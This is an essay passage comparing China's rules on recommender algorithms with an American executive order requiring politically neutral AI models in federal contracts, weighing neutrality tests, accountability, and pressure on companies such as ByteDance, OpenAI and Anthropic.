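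Equal treatment doesn't solve the problem either, because someone has to decide which disagreements deserve balance. A tester can pair an essay for higher taxes with one for lower taxes, but few people would want a model to argue equally well that vaccines do and don't cause autism. The FCC had to make the same kind of judgment under the fairness doctrine.

Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) conclude that complete neutrality is impossible but that developers can approximate it, for example by presenting several reasonable views or declining to take sides. Approximate neutrality is a better contract requirement than "shall be neutral." An agency could publish a set of paired requests, have readers from both parties grade the answers, and set a minimum score before it sees any bids. The test would still involve political choices, but vendors and the public could inspect them.

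### Two ways of naming values

Defenders of the Chinese system can argue that every recommender system promotes something, and that a company's choice to optimize for clicks is no more legitimate than a government's choice to optimize for public goals. China also required companies to let users turn off personalization and banned addictive models two years before California passed SB 976. Its 2022 rules protect delivery workers and older people too. European officials have had to build their cases about feed design one company at a time.

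The strongest objection is that people in China have little power to challenge the values these rules impose. The constitution promises freedom of speech, but courts can't strike down a national law for violating it. Newspapers can't campaign against the rules, and voters can't remove the people who wrote them. The officials who decide what is addictive also decide what is "positive", and they use the same registry and inspections for both. A parent who welcomes limits on Douyin therefore can't support them without also accepting Article 11.

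The case for the American order is that taxpayers shouldn't pay for tools that distort facts to suit their makers' politics. The order applies to only one customer, the federal government, and critics used two rounds of public comments to get the contract clause changed. Companies can challenge the order in court, and a later president can revoke it.

Yet the president who defined the forbidden ideology also controls the agencies that decide which models comply. Axios (2025) described the government as the technology industry's biggest buyer, so companies may adjust their public models to avoid trouble, just as broadcasters made adjustments when the FCC's chairman threatened their licences. OpenAI and Anthropic published their neutrality tests within four months of the order. They may have been responding to the order or to older complaints from users, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

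The rules differ most visibly in what happens to a company that refuses to comply. An American developer can give up federal contracts and keep its other customers, although Anthropic was also barred from supplying other companies' work for the Pentagon. ByteDance can't run Douyin in China without promoting the values in Article 6.
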